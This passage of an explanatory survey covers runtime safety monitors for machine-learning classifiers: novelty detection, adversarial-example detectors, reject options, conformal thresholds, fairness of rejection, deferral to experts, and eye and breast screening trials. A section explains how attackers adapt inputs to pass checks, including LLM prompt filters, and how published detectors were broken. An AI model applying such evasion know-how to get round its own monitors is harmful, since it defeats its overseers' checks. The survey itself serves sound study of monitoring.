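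The survey then sorts monitors by their place in the system. Internal monitors are part of the model, which learns during training to estimate its own uncertainty or to withhold predictions. External monitors are separate components, and may examine the model's inputs, its hidden layers, its outputs or data from other sensors. A separate safety team can develop an external monitor later without retraining the model. Input monitors are the most independent of these because they need no access to the model, but this also means they have little information about its weaknesses.

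Some input monitors reduce this disadvantage by learning from past failures. Ferreira and colleagues describe one that used camera images and other data from a self-driving car to predict when the automated system would disengage, based on the sequences that led to earlier disengagements. They suspect such monitors would work even better with access to the model's internal values.

They consider input monitoring effective only when the operating domain is clearly defined and the model is reliably free of errors inside it. Otherwise, they recommend methods fitted to the particular model. Few perception models are reliably free of errors inside their operating domain.

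The survey does not rank the methods, because published results conflict and researchers use different tests. In an earlier benchmark by Ferreira and others, several methods performed unsatisfactorily despite good results in their original papers. Most out-of-distribution detectors produced many false alarms and missed many errors when the benchmark counted the model's actual mistakes. Tests on stored data can also give overly optimistic results. One study found safety violations in simulation that such tests had missed.

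Most of the studies also don't examine what happens after the monitor raises a flag. The system can sometimes repair the image, for example by removing haze or water drops, but it must first identify what is wrong. Repair cannot help with a novel object such as the dog, because the model has no correct class for it even when the image is perfect.

### Why better detectors still miss novel inputs

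Li and colleagues think the problem is more fundamental than weak methods or inconsistent tests, because a classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained one on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. Its features for cats and dogs largely overlapped because training had not required it to tell them apart. The Mahalanobis score ranked a dog as more novel than an image from the training classes only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

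To find out how much of the problem lay in the features, Li and colleagues built an "oracle", a simple classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real novelty check cannot be trained this way, because engineers do not know in advance what will be novel. Even the oracle could not fully separate the two groups on difficult datasets. With the largest model they tested, which was trained on internet-scale data, it still wrongly ranked more than 5% of pairs of familiar and unfamiliar images. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, but their oracle could only draw a flat boundary between the groups, so a more flexible one might have done somewhat better.

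A second problem is that most features are irrelevant to any particular kind of novelty. When the researchers kept only the most useful combinations of features, the Mahalanobis score improved by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the unfamiliar images to find these combinations, and the combinations that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others.

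Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty fail for a different reason. A photograph of a desk and a keyboard makes the classifier unsure which label to give, although nothing in it is novel. A novel image may also share enough features with one class to produce a confident answer. On one set of striped textures, every uncertainty score that Li and colleagues tried did about as well as chance.

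In one study, the usual remedies for inputs from unfamiliar classes helped only in some cases. One remedy is to add a class for "anything else". A classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else, recognised that bottles and cans belonged to neither class, but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice. Another remedy is to train the model to be unsure about a large set of outliers. This improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy by more than 10% on distorted images of the familiar classes, which a model should ideally still recognise.

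Networks that estimate an image's probability under the training distribution do not solve the problem either. Deciding whether an image is novel also requires its probability among novel inputs, which nobody knows.

The strength of this critique depends on the purpose of the check. Li and colleagues give the example of a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples, checks based on uncertainty scores also accepted at least 95% of examples from a different collection. That collection poses the same kind of question, so the model may well have answered many of its questions correctly. Accepting these examples is a failure to detect novelty, but not necessarily a safety failure.

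### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, asked whether any algorithm could learn to detect novelty in general. The algorithm is trained only on examples from the familiar distribution, then used on a mixture of familiar and novel inputs. Detection is learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's error approaches the lowest error that its available decision rules allow. This must hold for every pair of familiar and novel distributions under consideration.

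They proved that detection is not learnable when those pairs are unrestricted. One obstacle is overlap between familiar and novel inputs. If the same image can be either, the best decision depends on how often it occurs among novel inputs, and the training data contain no information about that.

Even when familiar and novel inputs do not overlap, detection is often not learnable. Fang and colleagues proved a second impossibility result for decision rules of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs. These rules generally include neural networks of a fixed size. For ordinary fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice. In the simplest case, with one familiar class, the model would also have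 to be large enough to represent almost any way of dividing those images into familiar and novel.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they first strengthened the negative result. They let the algorithm use as many examples as each case requires, with no limit fixed in advance, and did not restrict its decision rules. Even so, detection was not always learnable when the only assumption was that familiar and novel inputs do not overlap. This disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues.

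An algorithm can learn to detect novel inputs if a gap of some minimum width separates them from the familiar ones. It can then accept every input within that distance of a training example. It never accepts a novel input, because none can be so close, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as examples accumulate. Nobody can say in advance how many examples it will need, unless the familiar inputs also fit inside a region of limited size. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results without a gap, if the probability of familiar or novel inputs changes smoothly from one input to the next.

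These assumptions are plausible for some tasks. A picture of a dinosaur looks very different from any road sign, and Fang and colleagues agree that detection can work when novel images differ clearly in both content and style. But fog thickens gradually, so there is no gap between clear images and foggy ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed partly because the standard test datasets have favourable properties. If so, a good score on such a dataset is weak evidence that a detector will work on a road or in a hospital where novel inputs resemble familiar ones more closely. Fang and colleagues advise against expecting any one detector to work everywhere.

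### Manipulated inputs

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model fail. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice. Unlike fog, an attacker can adapt to the novelty check by looking for alterations that both mislead the model and pass the check. Attackers can adapt to prompt filters for large language models in the same way.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting adversarial examples is closely linked to classifying them correctly, though many researchers had expected detection to be easier. Suppose a detector classifies an original image correctly and, for every alteration up to some size, either rejects the altered image or still classifies it correctly. In principle, anyone with this detector can build a classifier that never rejects an image and is correct for every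 alteration up to half that size.

The classifier first runs the detector on the altered image and uses its answer if it gives one. If the detector rejects the image, the classifier searches all images within half the original distance of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and uses the answer for that image instead. At least one such image exists, because the unaltered image qualifies. The answer is correct because the unaltered image and the image found are both within half the original distance of the altered image. They are therefore within the full distance of each other, where the detector never gives a wrong answer.

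The same reasoning applies to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust to small alterations can serve as a detector for alterations twice as large. Both constructions need a search that would take far too long in practice.

The proof is still useful for testing published claims. If a detector handles 90% of images under alterations of a given size, then a classifier exists that handles 90% under alterations half as large. On one standard set of small images, the best classifiers of the time managed about 79% at the smaller size in Tramèr's example, so a claim to have built such a detector deserves suspicion. This holds even though the classifier relies on an impractical search, because the search needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggested that a shortage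 of data was holding robust classifiers back more than a shortage of computing power.

Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. Researchers re-evaluated many of these detectors and broke them completely. The claims for detectors with mathematically proven guarantees were more modest and closely matched what the best guaranteed classifiers implied.

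The result applies to worst-case alterations of limited size. A check may still stop an attacker who does not know how it works, or one whose changes are large and clumsy. A check can also compare the image with information the attacker does not control, such as a map.

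## The reject option

A classifier can mislabel a sharp, ordinary photograph that passes every input check. A reject option evaluates each prediction and withholds the doubtful ones. Chow analysed the idea in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Researchers now also call it selective classification or abstention.

Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, define such a model as a predictor combined with a rejector. The predictor *h* has an answer *h*(*x*) for every input *x*, and the rejector decides whether to release it. Most rejectors compare a confidence score *c*(*x*) with a threshold *τ*, so the output *m*(*x*) of the combined model is

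*m*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) if *c*(*x*) ≥ *τ*, and ∅ otherwise

where ∅ is the explicit "no prediction". A perfect rejector would compare each answer with the truth and withhold exactly the wrong ones. Nobody knows the truth when the prediction is made, so a real rejector has to estimate how likely the answer is to be wrong.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar inputs

Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two reasons to reject. In ambiguity rejection, the input is familiar but the answer is uncertain. If a branch hides part of a speed-limit sign, the visible part may fit both 60 and 80, and more training images will not settle which it is. Ambiguity also arises when the model is too simple for its task, as when it separates two classes with a straight line although the true boundary is curved.

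In novelty rejection, the input is too different from the training data for anyone to trust the answer. The input may show a type of sign that the training data lacked, or come from a broken sensor. Here, more training data of the right kind would help.

Most classifiers can detect ambiguous inputs but not novel ones, because they learn how probable each class is for a given input, not how common such inputs are. For example, a decision tree sorts inputs into groups by applying a series of tests, and bases its confidence on the mix of classes among the training examples in each group. Even a very strange input ends up in one of these groups, and if all the training examples there were 60 signs, the tree classifies it as a 60 sign with full confidence. The novelty scores described under input checking are meant to detect such inputs.

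Some inputs are both novel and ambiguous. A foreign speed-limit sign in an unfamiliar typeface might get 0.48 for "60" and 0.45 for "80", just like the half-hidden sign, so a low score alone doesn't show whether an input is novel or ambiguous. If the system has one rejector for each cause, it can block the prediction whenever either rejects the input. But when both reject it, this rule doesn't identify the cause, and the right fallback may depend on the cause. Driving closer will probably resolve the half-hidden sign but not the foreign one. Hendrickx and colleagues recommend choosing the order of the rejectors carefully in such cases. Running the novelty check first makes sense because a classifier's scores mean little on inputs unlike its training data.

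### Chow's rule

How doubtful a prediction must be before the system withholds it depends on the costs. Suppose an error costs *E*, a rejection costs *R* and a correct prediction costs nothing. If the top answer is right with probability *p*, predicting costs (1 − *p*) × *E* on average, whereas rejecting always costs *R*. Rejecting is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × *E* is greater than *R*, which gives Chow's rule:

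reject when *p* < 1 − *R*/*E*

With *E* = 100 and *R* = 5, the threshold is 0.95. The system should give a prediction that has a 0.97 probability of being right, since its expected loss is 3, but reject one with a probability of 0.90, since its expected loss is 10 and rejecting it loses only 5. If the loss from rejecting is more than half the loss from an error, a two-class classifier should never reject, because its top answer always has a probability of at least 0.5.

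The rule fails when the score is not a true probability. Suppose a model reports 0.97 for a group of predictions but is right on only 90% of them. Because 0.97 is above the 0.95 threshold, the rule accepts them all, at an average cost of 10 each. Rejecting them would have cost 5 each. Underconfidence also wastes money. If the model reports 0.93 but is right 98% of the time, the rule rejects predictions at a cost of 5 each, when accepting them would have cost an average of 2.

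Hendrickx and colleagues therefore consider Chow's rule inappropriate for scores estimated from data, as nearly all scores are. They prefer Tortorella's method, which chooses the threshold from the error rates measured at each possible setting. The two methods are equivalent when the scores are exact. In the example, engineers would find from labelled data that predictions scored 0.97 are right only 90% of the time, and would raise the threshold.

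The costs are often harder to determine than the probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot driving system, where it is hard to assign a meaningful cost to disengaging. The cost of a rejection can also vary from moment to moment, although most research assumes it is constant. Rejecting the first distant view of a road sign does almost no harm, because a better view will follow, but rejecting the last view may leave the car without a speed limit.

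### Three architectures

Hendrickx and colleagues sort models with a reject option by how data flow between the predictor and the rejector when the system is running.

| Architecture | Data flow | Benefits | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated | The rejector examines the input first and passes accepted inputs to the predictor | Works with any predictor, including an existing one; saves the cost of running the predictor on rejected inputs; shows clearly why there is no prediction | Cannot see where the predictor struggles, so it is mostly limited to novelty |
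| Dependent | The predictor runs first, and the rejector judges its output or internal values | Can detect ambiguity; can extend an existing predictor | Only as good as the confidence score |
| Integrated | A single model returns either a class or a rejection | Training can optimise prediction and rejection together | Needs detailed knowledge of the predictor and perhaps a new training algorithm; nobody can tell the two functions apart inside the model |

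Only the separated rejector is a separate component, in effect an input check. It receives nothing from the predictor while the system is running, so a fault inside the predictor cannot corrupt it.

A dependent rejector relies on a score from the model it is supposed to guard, although it may look just as separate on a diagram. Engineers can easily verify its code, which can be a single comparison of that score with a threshold. But if a classifier has learned to recognise dogs by the absence of snow, it may give a bear on bare ground both the wrong label and a high score. The rejector then fails for the same reason as the predictor, which is a common-cause failure.

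Some dependent rejectors use more evidence than a single score. One method runs several models on the input and rejects it if they disagree, though models trained on the same data may make the same mistake. Another slightly changes the image, for example by rotating it, and checks whether the answer stays the same.

Engineers choose separately how to train the two parts. They can train the predictor first and add the rejector afterwards, which lets them reuse an existing model. If they train both together, the predictor need not fit examples that the rejector will reject anyway, but a change in the penalty for rejection may mean retraining both. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a design that combines joint training with separate operation. Its rejector learns during training which inputs the predictor gets wrong, then runs on its own to detect similar inputs.

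### The risk-coverage curve

Raising the threshold usually makes the released predictions more accurate but lowers coverage. A risk-coverage curve shows this trade-off by plotting selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs, against coverage. Multiplying selective risk by coverage gives the residual error, the share of all inputs for which the system releases a wrong prediction.

Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the trade-off for a neural network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They used the network's highest class score as the confidence score and set thresholds for several target error rates. Newer networks make fewer mistakes, but the results still illustrate the diminishing returns.

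| Target for selective risk | Coverage | Selective risk | Residual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 100% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 0.7% |

Stricter targets mean discarding more correct predictions for each wrong one. The ratio is slightly more than one to one when moving from no rejection to the 5% target, and about ten to one when moving from the 2% target to the 1% target.

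Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues, in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, suggest measuring both the share of errors that a rejector removes and the share of its rejections that are justified. At the 1% target, this rejector removes about 89% of the errors, but only about 27% of its rejections are justified.

The choice of score can matter as much as the threshold. On a harder set of photographs with 1,000 classes, Geifman and El-Yaniv also tried running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and using the variation in its output as the score. At 60% coverage, the error rate was more than 20% with this score, compared with 10% with the highest class score.

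### Why real rejectors fall short

A perfect rejector for the ten-class network would reach zero errors at a coverage of about 93.5%, because it would reject only the 6.5% of images that the network gets wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the distance between this ideal and a real rejector the selective classification gap. They trace it to five sources:

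- Some inputs are inherently ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would get them wrong.
- The model may be too simple for the task.
- The score may rank predictions badly, placing some wrong ones above right ones.
- A limited number of examples makes the threshold and the measured accuracy imprecise.
- Training may be imperfect, or conditions may change after it.

Better calibration does little to help a model separate right predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a wrong prediction has a score of 0.99 and a right one has 0.97. Recalibration might lower these to 0.90 and 0.85, which may be more accurate probabilities, but the wrong prediction still ranks higher, so no threshold can accept the right one and reject the wrong one. Calibration is essential for Chow's rule, which treats the score as a probability, but a threshold chosen from a risk-coverage curve needs only a good ranking.

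Rabanser and Papernot tested this on photographs in 100 classes with three sizes of network. Temperature scaling, a common recalibration method that divides the network's raw scores by a constant, improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. It can slightly alter the ranking of predictions when there are more than two classes. Averaging five independently trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it reorders the predictions. Some recalibration methods do harm. Histogram binning, for example, replaces a range of scores with a single value, so the rejector can no longer rank the predictions within that range.

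Engineers can check whether a better ranking is possible by training a second model to predict which of the classifier's answers are wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the classifier's own score does, the score is missing usable information. Otherwise, the remaining errors may be undetectable from the available data.

### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Engineers choose the threshold using held-out data, which are labelled examples not used for training. The simplest method is to take the lowest threshold at which the error rate on these examples meets the target. But the held-out examples may happen to be easy, and then the true error rate is higher than the measured one.

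Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm sorts the held-out examples by score and tries a series of thresholds. At each one, it counts the errors among the accepted examples and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate. If the bound is below the target, it tries a lower threshold to accept more examples, and otherwise it tries a higher one. All the bounds hold at once with a chosen probability, which was 99.9% in their experiments.

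However, the reported bounds look too tight. For the 1% target, the figures imply about 31 errors among 3,900 accepted held-out images. The paper's formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for those numbers, but the reported bound is 0.99%. The error rates measured on separate test images do not depend on this calculation.

Guaranteeing a very low error rate takes a lot of data. If the classifier makes no errors on *n* accepted examples, the upper bound *b* on its error rate for accepted inputs satisfies (1 − *b*)ⁿ = 0.001 at 99.9% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 accepted predictions are wrong would therefore take about 69,000 accepted examples with no errors.

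Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Conformal Risk Control*, offers a weaker guarantee that is easier to meet. It works for any bounded measure of harm that can only fall as the system becomes more cautious. Residual error fits this description, because raising the threshold can withhold a wrong prediction but never create one. For *n* held-out examples, the method picks the lowest threshold at which

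(accepted errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target

With 999 examples and a target of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine errors, because the calculation also counts the next, unseen input as an error, making ten in 1,000.

This guarantee holds on average over all the held-out sets the engineers might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that lets through more than 1%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's type of guarantee limits the chance of drawing such a set, which matters to a manufacturer that sets one threshold and installs it in every car.

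The original method does not cover selective risk, the error rate among accepted inputs, because that rate can rise as the threshold rises. Suppose a system accepts ten predictions and the only wrong one has the highest score. The selective risk is 10%. If the engineers raise the threshold until only two predictions remain, the selective risk rises to 50% because the wrong prediction is still accepted.

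Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the guarantee to such cases by adding a correction that depends on how much the error changes when one example is removed from the data used to choose the threshold. In a test with 1,000 held-out photographs and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated correction was only 0.6 percentage points, and it raised accuracy from just below the target to just above it. An older method with a high-probability guarantee was much more conservative and gave fewer predictions. The size of the correction is itself estimated from the held-out data. Angelopoulos does not prove that this estimate is reliable and leaves that to future work.

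All these guarantees assume that future inputs resemble the held-out ones. Formally, the examples must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the held-out and future examples together would not change their joint probability. Successive camera images break this assumption even on a familiar road, because many of them show the same sign. A thousand images of 50 signs therefore contain much less information than a thousand images of different signs.

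### When conditions change

Engineers can correct for some changes if they know what has changed. Suppose a tenth of the held-out images show night scenes, but the car will do half its driving at night. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to weight the examples to match, so that each night image counts five times and each day image about 0.56 times. The correction requires that signs mean the same by night as by day, and that the held-out data include the new conditions. Weighting cannot correct for fog, for example, if none of the held-out images show it.

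Without such a correction, rejection becomes less reliable just when the model makes more mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot added increasingly strong blur, noise and other defects to test images. They also tested a cancer detector on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of its training data. As the changes grew stronger, accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below that of a perfect rejector. The perfect rejector's accuracy already accounts for the classifier's additional mistakes, so the growing gap means the scores also became worse at identifying those mistakes. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that a rejector needs a more robust ranking or a separate safeguard that detects changed conditions, such as a distribution observer.

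*Know When to Abstain* (2025) distinguishes changes in how inputs look from changes that introduce new classes, and describes the first kind as underexplored in research on rejection. Many rejectors use scores from out-of-distribution detection but, as with input checks, the model may still be right about an input that looks unusual.

No method can guarantee accuracy on every input under arbitrary change. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a guarantee must either assume something about the change or allow the system to withhold some answers. The paper points to PQ learning, a theoretical framework from 2020 in which abstaining makes guarantees possible even under arbitrary change. Abstaining reduces coverage, and a system that receives only unfamiliar inputs may have to reject nearly all of them. A related approach tests a whole batch of new data and either accepts or rejects all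 of it, much like a distribution observer that can stop the model.

### Who gets rejected

A threshold can meet its target on average and still fail for a particular kind of input. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested rejection on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. They chose datasets on which models were known to rely on misleading cues, and divided each into groups by the true answer and the cue.

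In the X-ray dataset, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube. The model matters most for these patients, because their condition may be undiagnosed.

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the rejector withheld more predictions, but accuracy in the worst group, the one with the lowest accuracy before any rejection, did not always rise. It fell on photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise hair colour. On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some levels of coverage and fell at others. On the fifth, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, halving the coverage raised it from 65% to 75%. But accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%,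 so the gap between the two groups grew from 12 to 20 percentage points.

Rejecting low-confidence predictions can lower accuracy when a misleading cue makes the model confident in its mistakes. Suppose the model classifies 100 patients who have fluid but no tube, and is right about 45 of them. It is most confident about 40 of these patients, mainly because they have no tube, but is right about only 10 of the 40. If the rejector withholds the other 60 predictions, accuracy in this group drops from 45% to 25%. Jones and colleagues proved that for a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, rejecting more predictions steadily raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it if it starts below 50%.

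The researchers also compared each rejector with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group. The real rejectors did substantially worse on the worst group. The results show that average figures can hide this problem completely, but not how common it is elsewhere, because the researchers picked datasets with known misleading cues.

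The most effective remedy Jones and colleagues found was to train new models to minimise the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. These models were about equally accurate on all groups before rejection, and rejection then improved accuracy on every group. But this training requires a group label for each training example, and developers who do not know that their model relies on chest tubes will not have labelled them.

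Later work supports the main finding but also includes a milder case. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) formalizes the aim for models that predict quantities by requiring every group's error to fall as coverage falls. The paper proves that this holds if the model's features already contain everything relevant that group membership could reveal. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025), rejecting uncertain predictions made an income classifier more accurate overall, but its false negative rate differed between groups, by as much as 40 percentage points between white men and Black women.

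The milder case concerns models that predict whether students will answer questions correctly. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) found that when 20% of predictions were withheld overall, rejection rates were 19% to 22% for every gender category. Rates were higher for older students, at 22–29% in school years 9 to 11 compared with 15–18% in years 5 to 8. The paper does not classify this as unfair, since it found no group with more rejections than the difficulty of that group's predictions would justify.

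A low error rate for a group may mean only that the system rarely answers inputs from that group, so rejection rates need checking too. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) measures the coverage gap, which is the share of all inputs the system answers minus the share it answers in the group with the lowest coverage. If a system answers 80% of all inputs but only 30% of those from that group, the gap is 50 percentage points. The paper reports a group's error rate only if the system answered at least 25 images from that group, because error rates from smaller samples are too unreliable.

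One response is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) tests this on models that return a set of possible answers, meant to include the right one often enough. Separate thresholds protected the worst group far better than changes in training did, but they made the sets larger. In a task with two classes, land birds and waterbirds, the average set for the worst group grew from 1.08 to 1.28 answers, so at least 28% of that group's sets contained both classes and were as uninformative as a rejection.

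Separate thresholds also require the system to identify which group an input belongs to. A car can use the clock to adjust its threshold for road signs between day and night, but it can adjust for a dirty lens only if another component detects the dirt.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises rejectors based on confidence for penalising small groups. It proposes withholding a prediction only when the data rule out every fixed answer for a group. If half of 1,000 similar borrowers repaid their loans, the evidence rules out both "they repay" and "they default", so the model abstains. With only two such borrowers, the evidence may be too weak to rule out either answer, so the model predicts. A group's small size alone therefore does not cause rejections, but the rule is a poor fit for safety because it may let a model predict in rare cases, where it has the least evidence.

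Unequal rejection can also have legal consequences. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that help people decide on loans or assess the risk of reoffending. When such a system withholds uncertain predictions, some cases are decided with the model's help, and others wait for a person to decide without it. If a disproportionate share of the waiting cases involve people from an under-represented group, the rejection threshold may be unlawful discrimination under the United Kingdom's Equality Act 2010, even though it is the same for everyone. Sargeant and colleagues consider it legally safer to show every prediction and mark the uncertain ones with a yellow flag. They do not claim that the flag improves decisions, because that depends on how people respond to it.

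## Handing rejected cases to people

Many systems with a reject option pass the rejected cases to a person. Hendrickx and colleagues expect this to save time, because people then decide only a small number of cases. But the handover prevents harm only if the person is available in time, decides these cases better than the model would, and isn't misled by the handover itself.

Whether a person can respond in time depends mostly on whether the system can wait. *Planning for Mistakes* describes a driverless train that asks an operator, possibly a remote one, for help if an obstacle is still on the track after twenty seconds. A stopped train can wait for the answer. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres a second, so nobody could read a road sign for it in time. Disease screening can often wait for days, which makes handovers more practical.

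### Learning to defer

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same cost, whether the case goes to a leading specialist or a tired trainee. Learning to defer replaces this fixed cost with the errors that the person is likely to make. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier and a rejector on past cases for which they have both the correct answer and the expert's answer. If all errors cost the same, the best rule for an input *x* is

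defer when P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ P(classifier's top answer is right | *x*)

Suppose a hospital has four kinds of scan, with 100 of each, and knows how often the model and the radiologist are right on each kind. An ordinary rejector gives the radiologist the kinds that the model gets right less than 80% of the time.

| Kind of scan | Model alone | Radiologist alone | Ordinary rejector | Learning to defer |
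|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% right | 90% right | Model decides | Model decides |
| B | 70% right | 90% right | Radiologist decides | Radiologist decides |
| C | 70% right | 60% right | Radiologist decides | Model decides |
| D | 85% right | 97% right | Model decides | Radiologist decides |
| Errors in 400 scans | 80 | 63 | 70 | 48 |

Both rejectors hand over 200 scans, but learning to defer leads to 22 fewer errors. The ordinary rejector does worse than the radiologist working alone because it leaves the D scans to the model, which looks good enough on them even though the radiologist is much better.

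The model does poorly on the C scans, but the radiologist does worse, so the system leaves them to the model, which still gets 30 wrong. The rule only picks the better of the two. If neither is good enough, the hospital needs another option, such as a further test.

Mozannar and Sontag's framework can also include a penalty for using the expert's time. If each handover adds a penalty equal to 0.15 of an error, the radiologist has to be at least 15 percentage points more accurate than the model to justify it. The system then hands over only the B scans. If the total penalty for deferring is constant, whoever receives the case, the problem becomes the ordinary reject option.

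In practice, engineers have to estimate the two probabilities. The obvious way is to train the classifier as usual, train a second model to predict when the expert is right, and compare their estimates. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail if the classifier is too simple for the whole task. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the classifier can only separate classes with a straight line. Training the classifier on its own produces a compromise that fits neither group. If it is trained together with the rejector, the line can be fitted to the smaller group because the expert handles the larger one.

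Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the classifier's list of classes. Training always rewards the correct label, and it also rewards "defer" on cases the expert got right. They prove that the ideal solution follows the rule above, though a model trained on limited data may fall short of it. A classifier that specialises in this way may also do poorly on the cases it hands over, so its answers are a bad substitute when the expert is absent.

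The expert may have information that the model does not, such as a patient's history. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out that a person can therefore outperform even the best possible classifier.

### Refused photographs in eye screening

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness. IDx-DR is software that looks for it in photographs taken at ordinary doctors' offices and gives a result without a specialist. An image-quality algorithm, a type of input check, first examines four photographs. If they are not good enough, the operator tries again, up to three attempts in all. If those attempts fail, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and makes up to three more. The system returns "insufficient quality" only if these also fail.

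In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Certified photographers also took more detailed images, which a specialist centre graded for 852 participants. The software rejected 33 of these (3.9%). Among the other 819, it detected 173 of the 198 people with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The other 25 people with disease got a negative result, so in ordinary use they would not be referred.

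Ten of the 33 refused participants had the disease, and the reported sensitivity of 87% excludes them. The process finds 173 of the 208 people with disease, or 83%, if no refused patient sees a specialist. It finds 183, or 88%, if they all do and the specialist makes no mistakes. The trial could not show which figure is more realistic, because the participants had the specialist photographs taken anyway. In ordinary use, a refused patient needs another appointment, and Abràmoff and colleagues note that fewer than half of patients with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations.

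Keeping the refusal rate low also took effort. About 35% of participants needed at least one repeat attempt, and 24% needed the eye drops, which can take half an hour to work.

The manufacturer reports use in more than 1,000 clinics, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Refusals can be much more common in practice than in this trial. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a review of retinopathy systems in clinical use, reports that 3% to 24% of images were refused across several studies. In another study, the software refused 36% of images and an ophthalmologist only 16%. The ophthalmologist could therefore read at least 20 of every 36 images that the software refused, so it made sense to hand those over. If neither can read an image, the patient needs a new photograph or a direct examination of the eye,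 not a second opinion on the same image.

Patients who already have an eye problem are more likely to have their cases rejected and so to depend on the handover to a person. Six studies in the review found that cataracts or other clouding of the eye interfered with the images. In the IDx-DR trial, 48% of the 73 participants without a complete result had a cloudy or ungradable lens, compared with 10% of the rest.

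### Breast screening

In Germany's breast-screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for further tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the PRAIM study, in which radiologists at 12 sites could use software with a reject option.

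The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal, classed 1.5% as highly suspicious and gave no prediction for the other 42%. Radiologists still read every examination. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination to be harmless, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious region so that the radiologist could reconsider. Radiologists therefore formed their own opinion before seeing the alert, which limits over-trust in the software.

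An earlier test of this approach on stored scans suggested that the software could help even though it performed worse overall than the average radiologist. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI*, the software alone found 84.6% of cancers, the average radiologist found 87.2%, and the two combined found 89.8%. The combination also raised fewer false alarms than either alone.

PRAIM covered 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one radiologist used the software. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in this group and 5.7 in the control group, with similar recall rates. The alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged normal.

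The adjustment matters because radiologists chose which examinations to read with the software. Some used it mainly for examinations tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this and ran several checks that supported their result, but random assignment would have provided stronger evidence.

They also calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged normal. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15% lower. They counted the 20 cancers as missed, but couldn't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists overlooked. Those appear only later, as interval cancers, diagnosed between screening rounds.

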